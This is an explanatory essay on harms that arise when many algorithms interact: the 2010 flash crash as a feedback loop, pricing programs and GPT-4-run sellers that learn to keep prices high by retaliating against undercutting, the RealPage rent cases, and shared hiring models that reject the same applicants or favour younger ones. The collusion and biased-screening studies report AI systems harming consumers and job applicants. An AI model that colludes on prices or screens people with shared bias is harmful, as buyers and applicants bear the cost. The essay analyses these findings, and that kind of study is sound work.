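None of these traders could have absorbed the fund's sale. In the version of the study published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500, while the fund was selling 75,000. Most of the excess went to traders who were probably selling shares at the same time and could therefore take on more E-minis without much risk.

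Surprisingly, the high-frequency traders behaved normally. The statistical relationship between their holdings and the price did not change significantly while prices were falling, although the market makers' did. On an ordinary day, high-frequency traders tend to sell just before the price drops. They made about 34% of all sales that accepted a waiting buyer's offer, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts before a fall. They did much the same on 6 May. Shortly before the pause, they also sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price fell sharply at the same time. A search for a malfunctioning program would probably have found no fault in any of the 16 high-frequency accounts.

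It is harder to say how much of the fall these traders caused. The 2014 version of the study states that they "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The 2017 version draws no causal conclusion from the same kind of regression, because prices and holdings are "jointly determined". This more careful reading of the evidence is the better one. Outsiders can't easily check either version, since the CFTC closed academic access to the data after the first results came out.

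### The dispute over the trigger

The official report treats the fund's sale as the trigger. The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. CME Group (2010) replied that the sale was a genuine hedge and that its markets had functioned properly. In a separate review, CME Group counted about 1.6 million contracts traded between 2 and 3 p.m., so even the whole order would have been less than 5% of that hour's volume.

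The exchange had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The comparison is also misleading, because the 1.6 million includes every contract that a fast trader bought and resold seconds later. A better comparison is with investors who ended the day having mostly bought or mostly sold. While prices were falling, the sellers in this group sold about 34,000 more contracts than the buyers bought. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in the same period, roughly the whole difference. That doesn't prove the fund's selling was necessary for the crash, because the other sellers were reacting to the falling price and would have traded differently without the fund.

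Researchers also disagree about how the program sold. The data company Nanex argued that the program never placed orders that would execute immediately, which would mean that its orders stayed open until buyers accepted the price. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at whatever price is available.

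In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, police in London arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader whom American authorities accused of contributing to it. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price rather than to trade. A large fake sell order can scare off buyers by making it look as if many people want to sell. Sarao had faced 22 charges with a combined maximum of 380 years, but had helped prosecutors so much in catching other market cheats that the Justice Department asked for leniency. The sentence was the four months Sarao had already spent in jail, plus a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times (2020), in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, wrote only that the bogus trades "may have contributed" to the sell-off. The conviction doesn't show that the crash depended on the spoofing.

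The day after the official report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". That view fits the evidence best. The fund's sale and Sarao's orders are both possible triggers, but either would probably have done much less damage on a calm day with plenty of buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues point to an economic model in which such fragility is normal. Market makers pay a cost for being constantly available, so they choose to hold too little to absorb a sudden rush of sales. A crash can then happen without any bad news about the companies whose shares are falling.

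### A loop with a gain

A causal graph of the crash needs an arrow from selling to the price, since sales push the price down. It also needs an arrow from the price to selling, since a lower price sets off stop-loss orders and makes other traders sell. Together, the two arrows make the graph cyclic. Removing either one would misrepresent the crash. Without the second arrow, the crash would be the direct effect of one large sale, and without the first, traders would be responding to a fall that their selling doesn't deepen.

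Suppose that an initial shock lowers the price by s points, and that each fall leads to enough selling to cause a further fall g times as large. The number g is the gain of the loop. The total fall is

F = s + gs + g²s + g³s + …

The terms after the first add up to g times the total, so F = s + gF, which gives F = s/(1 − g) as long as g is between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens after a one-point shock, counting the shock itself as the first round.

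| Gain g | Fall after 5 rounds | Fall after 20 rounds | Final total | Solution of F = s + gF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | none | none |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 187 | none | −5 |

The formula separates the trigger from the fragility of the market. The argument about the fund and Sarao concerns the shock, s, while the shortage of buyers affects the gain, g. A fall of 50 points, a little less than the E-mini's, could come from a shock of 25 points with a gain of 0.5, or from a shock of 5 points with a gain of 0.9. In the second case, reducing the gain to 0.8 would halve the fall, and so would halving the shock.

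The fund's 9% rule had its own gain, although it affected the speed of selling and not the price directly. Each contract the program sold added one to the market's volume, which allowed the program to sell another 0.09 contracts in the next minute. If fast traders passed each contract on four more times within the minute, the gain was 0.45. The gain would have reached 1 if each contract had changed hands about 11 times. The program would still have stopped at 75,000 contracts, but it would have reached that total much faster.

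Estimating the gain from trading records is difficult. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (Desai, Parimi and Singh, 2026) shows why with a simple loop in which one variable has an effect of +1 on another. An ordinary regression on data from the running loop estimated the effect at −0.125, which has the wrong sign. Adding an outside disturbance unrelated to anything else in the loop, and measuring the response, gave an estimate of 0.99. Nobody can run that experiment on a crashing market, so Kirilenko and colleagues were right not to interpret their regressions causally.

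### Three ways to repair the graph

The simplest fix is to give each variable a separate copy for every time step. This version can represent the whole path of a crash, even when g is above 1 and there is no final total.

Representing selling and price separately at each time step makes the model large and requires detailed knowledge of how traders behave. With one-second steps, the two variables become about 1,600 between 2:32:00 and 2:45:28. One second is also too long, because the last plunge took half a second, so selling and price would still affect each other within a single step. Millisecond steps require about 1.6 million variables. A modeller can write a rule once and reuse it at every step, but has to know how traders react on that timescale and whether their reactions change as buyers disappear. The trade records that Kirilenko and colleagues used preserve the order of trades but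 give times only to the nearest second.

Another option is to keep the loop in the graph. A cyclic structural causal model has the same kind of rules as an ordinary causal graph, but its solutions are values that satisfy all the rules at once. In the example, the rule is F = s + gF, and the model needs only one copy of each variable. As Desai and colleagues explain, a model of this kind describes where a loop settles. It doesn't describe how the loop gets there or whether it settles at all.

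In the last row of the table, the gain is 1.2 and the equation's only solution is −5, which would mean that a downward shock leaves the price five points higher. In the actual process, the price falls further every round and never approaches that value. The equation has a solution for every g except 1, but the loop settles only if g lies between −1 and 1, so outside that range there is no settled state for a graph to represent.

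A negative gain means that traders push back against each change. At a gain of exactly −1, a one-point shock produces a total fall that alternates between one point and zero forever. The equation gives half a point, which is the correct average, though the total fall is never half a point at any moment. Desai and colleagues warn more generally that agreement between long-run averages and a model of the settled state doesn't show that a system is stable.

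The third repair is to collapse the loop into one node, which Desai and colleagues call condensation. The graph then has a single node for "the market", with a shock as its input and the total fall as its output. Anyone can redraw a graph this way, but the new node is useful only if someone can state the output for each input, which requires the equations inside the loop to have a unique solution.

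Condensation also doesn't show whether the loop settles. Nor does it show how the loop makes its outputs move together. Someone who sees only the prices of two funds may notice that they jump at the same moments for no visible reason, when the cause is the hidden activity of the same traders. Condensation also omits how much slower the rest of the system has to be before the loop can safely be treated as settled. In one of the engineering examples, a line of vehicles, a supervising controller had to be about five times slower than the loop for the condensed node to predict its average behaviour well, and about 76 times slower to predict its random variation to within 10%.

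These results come from engineered systems with fixed linear rules, so the numbers don't transfer to markets. The underlying problem does transfer, and it is probably worse in markets. A market's gain depends on the price, rising as buyers leave and falling when low prices attract them back. A single fixed g can't explain why the E-mini recovered. The explanation needs a balancing loop, in which low prices attract buyers, as well as the reinforcing one.

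### How the pause cut the loop

The safeguard on the E-mini stopped all trades for five seconds if a chain of stop orders was about to push the price more than six points up or down. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then restarted the market with an auction that matched the waiting orders at a single price.

In causal terms, the pause was an intervention on the price. For five seconds new sell orders could not push the price down, so the arrow from selling to the price disappeared, breaking the feedback loop. The graph with time steps and the cyclic model can both show this directly, but the condensed graph can't, because the pause happens inside the node.

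Pausing trading for a few seconds reduces the total fall only if the gain is lower when trading resumes. With a gain of 0.9, a one-point shock would lower the price by 4.1 points after five rounds. If trading paused then and resumed exactly as before, the price would fall another 5.9 points. But if the pause gave buyers time to return and the gain dropped to 0.5, the price would fall only about 0.7 points more. The auction therefore matters as much as the delay, since it lets buyers and sellers gather before anyone trades.

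The safeguard needed no information about who was selling or why, so it would have worked the same way whether the trigger was the fund, Sarao, or thousands of worried investors. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more use of short pauses. They preferred pauses to taxes or fees on high-frequency trading, since the traders would pass these costs on to everyone else.

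The evidence that the pause ended the fall is good but not conclusive. The price steadied as soon as trading resumed, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But there was only one pause that afternoon, and low prices might have brought buyers back anyway. The pause also covered only the E-mini, so it could not protect the individual shares that were still falling.

### From fixed rules to AI agents

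*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "destabilising dynamics" among seven factors that make groups of AI agents risky. The paper warns that systems which adapt to one another can become unpredictable and produce cycles, chaos, sudden shifts from one pattern of behaviour to another, and dangerous feedback loops. It cites research on the flash crash as evidence that errors acceptable in isolation can compound in a network of agents. When the paper was written, groups of AI agents were still fairly rare, but some were already trading assets worth millions of dollars. Developers mostly tested each system alone, which can't measure how much a feedback loop running through several systems amplifies a change.

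The 2010 evidence supports the basic worry, because programs that each did roughly what their owners wanted together produced a result that no owner intended. Prices in the market for US government debt made a similar sudden jump on 15 October 2014, so the 2010 crash was not an isolated event.

The flash crash is less informative about agents that learn. The fund's program followed one fixed rule, and the high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern even during the crash. An AI agent might change its strategy after a loss, as some pricing algorithms do, so a feedback gain measured last month could be wrong today.

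Many agents built on the same model may react to news in the same way. Suppose that 100 agents each have a 30% chance of selling after a fall, and that each one that sells adds 0.02 to the gain. The average gain is 0.6. If the agents decide independently, the chance that at least 50 sell, which would bring the gain to at least 1, is about one in 45,000. If they all make the same choice, there is a 30% chance that they all sell, which would bring the gain to 2. Testing any one agent would show the same 30% chance of selling in both cases.

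The flash crash involved a hedging program, high-frequency traders, arbitrageurs and small investors' stop-loss orders, all following different rules for different reasons, so it isn't evidence for this mechanism. A variety of agents would reduce the risk of everyone selling at once, but would not prevent a crash like the one in 2010.

The pause may be the hardest part to copy. All E-mini trades went through one exchange, which could stop them within a fraction of a second. AI agents that trade in many places, or make deals directly with each other, may have no shared system that anyone could pause.

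## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement

Programs that set the prices of everyday goods can do harm that lasts for years, whereas the flash crash was over in 36 minutes. Some of these programs learn how rivals react and settle on prices well above the competitive level. Their owners don't have to agree on anything, and the programs don't have to exchange any information except prices. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is hard to address under competition law, which mostly targets explicit agreements.

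### Why neither seller undercuts

Two shops sell the same product. Each week, each shop sets a high or low price, and its profit depends on both shops' prices.

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| A charges the high price | 10 each | A earns 0, B earns 15 |
| A charges the low price | A earns 15, B earns 0 | 5 each |

If the shops competed for only one week, both would charge the low price, since it earns more whatever the other shop does.

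Repetition changes this. Suppose each shop uses a program that charges the high price until the other shop undercuts it, and the low price ever after. A shop that undercuts gains 5 this week but loses 5 in every later week. If a dollar of profit next week is worth δ dollars this week, the later losses are worth

5δ + 5δ² + 5δ³ + … = 5δ/(1 − δ),

which is at least 5 when δ is at least 0.5. High prices can therefore last if next week's profit counts for at least half as much as this week's.

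A milder punishment also works if the shops are more patient. If both return to the high price after two weeks of low prices, the loss is 5δ + 5δ², so δ must be at least about 0.62. A single week of punishment won't deter any shop that values next week's profit even slightly less than this week's.

The harm arises from the two strategies together. Against a rival that always charges the low price, either program would also charge the low price from the second week on, so an inspector who tested it against such a rival would see ordinary competition. Each program is also a sensible way to make money when the rival is using the other.

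### Programs that learn to retaliate

The arithmetic shows that high prices can last, but not that a program would learn to sustain them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs using a simple learning method called Q-learning would do so. Each program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge after every combination of last period's prices. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, there are 225 combinations and 3,375 scores. After each period, the program updates one score, using the profit it has just earned and the profit it expects from then on. It starts by choosing prices at random, then increasingly chooses the price with the highest score. Nobody told the programs anything about the market or instructed them to collude.

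Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and nearly all of them ran until both programs' strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition, and πᴹ is the profit if one monopolist controlled both firms. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, the average gain was between 70% and 90%, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of those two settings. In the main experiment it was 85%. For the two shops above, that would mean weekly profits of 9.25 each instead of 5.

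High profits alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might not have learned that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues tested this by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the researchers used programs with no memory, which can't retaliate, or programs that gave little weight to future profits. Together, these tests are convincing evidence that retaliation kept prices high.

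The obvious objection is that Q-learning is very slow. At one typical setting, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation before using them. But training against one rival is only partly useful against another. When the researchers gave trained programs new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

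Another objection is that two sellers are easier to coordinate than many. Suppose n sellers share a market equally, an undercutter takes all of it for one period, and a price war then eliminates everyone's profit. High prices last only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. In the experiments, the profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It also fell below 60% when one firm kept entering and leaving the market at random. These gains are still large, but no experiment had more than four sellers, so the results are much better evidence about local duopolies than about markets with dozens of competitors.

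### Petrol stations in Germany

Petrol stations often have only one or two nearby rivals, and German stations have to report every price change to a public authority. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), Assad, Clark and colleagues used these records, covering every German station from January 2016 to December 2018, to study what happened when pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

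The records don't show which stations used the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017.

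After adoption, margins rose by about 9% on average. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In markets with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted, but rose by about 38% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted. Stations in these markets had also become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but there was no comparable change in how they responded to price rises.

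The weakest part of the study is how it identifies adopters. A station might change its pricing because it has a new manager, who might also be better at raising margins. Assad and colleagues tried to remove this effect by predicting each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had apparently adopted. The size of the increase is also uncertain, since the estimate was 28% in the 2020 version of the paper. The best reply to these doubts is that margins didn't rise at stations without competitors. Misidentified adopters, better managers or software that predicted demand more accurately should have affected those stations too.

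The software therefore probably weakened competition. It is less clear whether the programs learned to collude, because rival stations may have bought from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a shorter article based on the same research, discusses how a supplier can act as a hub that coordinates the firms using its software. The year's delay fits learning better, since a supplier that coordinated its customers could have raised prices sooner. Coordination without software can also be slow. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol retailers that had three years of price wars and experiments before a new system of price signals brought them stable profit growth.

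In a two-station market, margins rise only if both stations adopt pricing algorithms, so each adoption passes the but-for test, unlike the choices of the 1,000 law firms. The harm therefore isn't structural under Google DeepMind's definition, although it arises from incentives and interactions, as structural harms do. Either station could have kept prices down, but only by giving up the higher margin.

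### Sellers run by language models

Language models learn from text before anyone uses them to set prices, so the objection about slow learning is weaker for them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two sellers run by GPT-4 into nearly the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, each model received up to 100 periods of past prices along with its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation or retaliation or reveal that the rival was also a computer program.

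The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, for 300 periods per run. The first set repeated that profit was the main goal. The second pointed out that a seller who charges less than its competitor will usually sell more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the first set led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's, even though a regulator would find nothing objectionable in those instructions.

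Fish and colleagues then tested whether the models set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers rewound each run to various early periods and replaced one model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. When that model set its price again, it chose substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between what the models write and what they charge. But since so few sentences mention price wars, avoiding them is probably only part of the explanation.

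The 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model though no longer current, and with sellers that use different kinds of pricing agent. Researchers still dispute how well collusion survives differences between sellers. If one shop in the earlier example has a δ of 0.9 and the other 0.4, the impatient shop will undercut, since it values its future losses at only 3.3. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) studies whether such differences, which are normal in real markets, break up collusion among sellers based on DeepSeek-R1. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) puts different language models in the same market and concludes that mixing them doesn't reliably break up collusion.

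Researchers have also begun to test regulation in these simulated markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reproduces the two-seller experiment to do this. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes a related experiment in which an enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but telling the models not to collude didn't.

There is less evidence from real firms. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and others (2026), who found that AI jobs' share of all pricing jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Higher markups could come from collusion or from better predictions of what customers will pay. To tell these two causes apart, researchers would need a comparison like the one between German stations with and without competitors.

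### Putting strategies in the graph

An ordinary causal graph treats a seller's price like any other variable, with a fixed rule that determines its value. An influence diagram instead has decision nodes for choices, chance nodes for events that nobody in the model controls, and utility nodes for what the decision-maker wants. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that an influence diagram covers only one decision-maker. A multi-agent influence diagram gives each participant its own decisions and utilities, so it can represent a rival's strategic choices too.

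To show two weeks of competition between the two shops, the diagram needs four decision nodes, one for each shop's price each week, and four utility nodes, one for each shop's profit each week. Each week's two prices point to both shops' profits for that week. Both first-week prices also point to both second-week prices, because each shop knows what the other charged before it sets its next price. No arrow connects the two prices in the same week, because the shops choose them simultaneously.

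A causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram whose arrows are causal, so an analyst can use it to predict the effects of interventions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adds a node for each decision, representing the rule a shop uses to make it. An arrow from one rule to another means that the best choice of the second depends on the first. Each shop's best rule depends on its rival's, so these arrows form a cycle. This is feedback between strategies, unlike the flash crash, where sales and prices affected each other in turn. A solution is a pair of rules that are best responses to each other.

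The extra layer matters when someone changes a seller's program. Suppose both shops use the punishing program, and a regulator requires shop A to use one that ignores B's past prices. A's owner chooses a program that always charges the high price, which A was already charging. On an ordinary graph, B's rule stays the same, so B keeps charging the high price unless A undercuts it, and A never does. The graph therefore predicts that both shops will keep earning 10 a week and that the regulation will have no effect.

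But B can now undercut A without being punished. If B's program learns, or B's owner replaces it, B will charge the low price and earn 15 a week while A earns nothing. A's owner will then switch to a program that always charges the low price, and both shops will earn 5. The regulation therefore works, contrary to the prediction from the ordinary graph.

Assuming fixed rules can also make an intervention look more effective than it is. When Calvano and colleagues gave their programs new partners, profits fell, but the programs then adapted and most of the collusion returned. A model that kept the programs' strategies fixed would have predicted a lasting fall. An ordinary graph is adequate when strategies stay the same, as in the forced price cut, provided it includes the right rules for retaliation. It fails when a change to one program leads the rival to change its strategy.

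An ordinary causal model can still be a useful starting point. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) show in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* how to turn one into a model of several interacting agents by treating each agent's move as an intervention on a variable.

Forecasting prices is hard even with the right graph. If δ is above 0.5, a pair of punishing programs and a pair that always charges the low price are both solutions, and an analyst can't tell from the graph which pair the sellers will reach. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, identical pairs of programs settled on different prices in different sessions, depending on what had happened while they were learning.

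### RealPage and the common vendor

Renters in the United States who sued over apartment rents could point to a more definite cause. In late 2022 and early 2023, they filed a series of class actions against RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software, and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The renters alleged that landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and used its recommendations to raise rents together instead of competing.

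In a graph of these allegations, arrows run from each landlord's data to RealPage's software, and from the software to each landlord's rents. The software is a common cause of rents that landlords would otherwise have set separately. A court could intervene there, for example by stopping the vendor from pooling its customers' data. A graph of two shops that use separate learning programs has no such shared node.

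No court has decided whether the renters' account is correct. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported in November that a federal court in Tennessee had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settling defendants deny wrongdoing but have agreed to change their business practices. The defendants it lists are landlords and property managers, and RealPage is not among them.

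RealPage has settled with the federal government and argues that the settlement also ends the states' claims. A group of states has asked a North Carolina court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In the Tennessee case, five attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the private settlements bar them from bringing claims on behalf of residents.

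Drivers in California similarly claim that petrol stations handed their pricing to a common algorithm with access to confidential information, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*. They are suing only under California's antitrust law, which the state amended effective January 2026.

If a common vendor is removed, landlords in a town with few competitors could replace its software with separate programs that learn to retaliate, and rents might rise again without any pooled data. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities who suspect collusion obtain the pricing programs and run them in a simulated market, which they could not do with human managers. Because the collusion depends on how the programs interact, the authorities would have to run the rivals' programs together, long enough for them to adapt.

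## Many employers relying on the same hiring model

A shared vendor can do harm even when its customers never react to one another. A hiring model that many employers use is a common cause of decisions they would otherwise make separately, like the rent-setting software in the RealPage case. In hiring, the harm falls on job applicants, and a causal graph can represent it without feedback loops or strategies.

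Suppose a million qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so the expected number of people rejected by all ten is about 0.1. But if all ten employers use the same model, and it wrongly rejects the same people every time, 200,000 people are rejected by all ten.

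In both cases, every employer's error rate is 20% and wrongful rejections total two million. With independent errors, about 890,000 people are wrongly rejected at least once, but practically no one is rejected by every employer. With the shared model, 800,000 people are never wrongly rejected, and the other 200,000 are wrongly rejected by every employer.

### The shared model as a common cause

The graph for one applicant starts with a variable for whether the shared model misjudges that person. Arrows run from it to the ten employers' decisions, and from each decision to the outcome E, rejection everywhere. If R equals 1 when an employer rejects the applicant and 0 when it doesn't, the rule for E is

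E = R₁ × R₂ × … × R₁₀.

When the employers screen separately, this rule stays the same, but each decision has its own source of error instead of the shared one.

Unlike the 700 law firms, each employer here passes the but-for test, because one acceptance would have kept the applicant from being shut out. One employer can also prevent most of the harm. If it replaces the shared model with an equally inaccurate but independent one, the number of people with ten rejections falls from 200,000 to 40,000. If a second employer does the same, the number falls to 8,000. The harm therefore isn't structural under Google DeepMind's definition. It may persist anyway, because an employer that switches still wrongly rejects 20% of its applicants and gains nothing.

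An employer that changes hiring tools may also find it hard to tell whether it has switched to a different underlying model. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents the chain of suppliers as a graph, with models and datasets as nodes and arrows for dependence. Two competing hiring tools may share a base model several steps back without either employer knowing. A downstream firm may also be unable to reverse a change to that base model by adjusting its own product.

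### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. If two pumps each fail once in a hundred times, both should fail together once in ten thousand, unless something like a flood or a maintenance error disables both. The beta-factor method splits each component's failure probability Q into a common part, βQ, and an independent part, (1 − β)Q. For m components,

P(all fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ᵐ.

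Engineers use maintenance records to estimate β, the share of component failures that come from a common cause. If 8 out of 100 pump failures happened in events that disabled both pumps, β is 0.08. Both pumps then fail together about nine times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When there are too few records, engineers use checklists that score how different the components are and how well they are separated.

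In the hiring example, the expected number of people rejected by all ten employers is 0.1 if the decisions are independent. It rises to 2,000 with a β of 0.01 and to 20,000 with a β of 0.1. With ten employers, the independent part adds almost nothing to these totals, so an analyst who wants to forecast this harm should put most of the effort into estimating β, even though β has no effect on any employer's accuracy.

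The method assumes that a common cause disables every component at once. This assumption fits ten copies of one model, but different models may share only some of their errors. Engineers have extended the method to handle partial overlaps, but the extensions need more parameters and data.

### When a better algorithm makes hiring worse

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It can hurt employers as well as applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluators, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate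 on its ranking.

Their theorem needs two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking is better, on average, than the second candidate on that same ranking. The second is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by adopting, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two firms would hire better people overall if both kept their own human evaluators.

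Suppose that one of three candidates is excellent and the other two would add nothing. In the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's likelihood by a fixed factor. Suppose this factor is 2 for human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. The humans then rank the excellent candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives each firm's chance of hiring that candidate.

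| | B uses its own evaluators | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A uses its own evaluators | 44.2% each | A 43.1%, B 46.3% |
| A uses the algorithm | A 46.3%, B 43.1% | 43.8% each |

A and B each gain by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, the chance that either of them hires the excellent candidate is 87.6%, down from 88.4% with separate evaluators. The firm that hires second can no longer correct its rival's mistake with a fresh evaluation.

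The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival already uses it does equally well by adopting it or keeping its own evaluators. If both firms use the algorithm, each therefore gets what a firm would get by keeping its own evaluators while its rival used the algorithm. By the second condition, this is less than each would get if neither used it. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives the firm a reason to adopt it, but still leaves both firms worse off than if neither had.

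The loss is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4% of the total value of the people hired, and in another, with three firms, each firm's outcome falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. A much more accurate algorithm improves hiring even when every firm uses it. The result also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. The Mallows model always meets the conditions, but under Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare.

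The theorem therefore supports the claim that a model's accuracy for one employer is a poor guide to collective results more strongly than the claim that employers face a large loss. Kleinberg and Raghavan's measure of welfare also adds up the quality of the people hired, so it doesn't reflect whether employers reject the same applicants.

### Measuring shared rejections

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure of outcome homogenisation, the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They divide the observed rate at which people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker by the rate expected if those outcomes were independent. In the opening example, the ratio is 1 when the employers' errors are separate and nearly 2 million when they share a model.

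Their experiments predate today's language models. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

The ratio is hard to compare across markets. If two employers each reject 75% of applicants, the ratio can't exceed 1.33, even if they reject exactly the same people. The share of people rejected everywhere is easier to interpret, and later studies report it.

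*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether different models make different mistakes. Among 71 models answering one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. With 349 models and another question set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and design. Those models are now old, but the pattern suggests that improving accuracy won't by itself make models' errors more diverse.

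The researchers then had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In simulated markets, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When all firms share one model, 75% of applicants get no interviews, however many firms there are. When the firms used different language models, the figure fell to around 20%, still far above the roughly 0.3% expected if 20 firms chose independently at random.

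Fitting the beta-factor formula to the 20% result gives a β of about 0.27, which would be alarming for a pair of pumps. But some of those applicants were unqualified for the job. That is also a common cause, and an employer would want its model to respond to it.

The same problem affects the most detailed recent study, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026). It tested ten open models from different developers, each before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give more useful answers. In each trial, a model saw a vacancy and two candidate profiles and chose one candidate to call back. The study used ten pairs of profiles for each of 76 occupations. The researchers made eight versions of one profile in each pair, each with a different combination of race, gender and age signalled by name and graduation date, and ran each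 version 20 times.

The researchers counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. The rate of systemic exclusion rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. If each model had turned down a random half of the candidates, the rate would have been about 1%. After post-training, the rate averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

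Most of the overall rise probably isn't due to bias. After post-training, the models' choices depended more on skills, degrees and job titles, and the models chose the same candidate as the better match much more often. Ten models that always chose the better match would all reject the weaker candidate in every pair, so the exclusion rate would be about 50%. The overall rate therefore can't measure harm. The age gap is stronger evidence, because the researchers varied age while keeping the rest of the profile fixed. Post-training increased the bias against older candidates in eight of the ten models, and by 3.6 percentage points on average.

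The models were small enough to run on a single chip, and they were given structured profiles instead of full résumés. Real employers also use different instructions and thresholds, which might reduce the overlap. The study shows that models from ten developers can acquire the same bias, but it does not measure how many people that bias has kept out of work.

### When a shared ranking helps applicants

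Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which shared rankings are good for applicants on average. The market has 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each, and applicants differ in which firms they prefer. A firm whose first choice turns it down makes an offer to the next person. Thirty people end up without a job whatever method the firms use.

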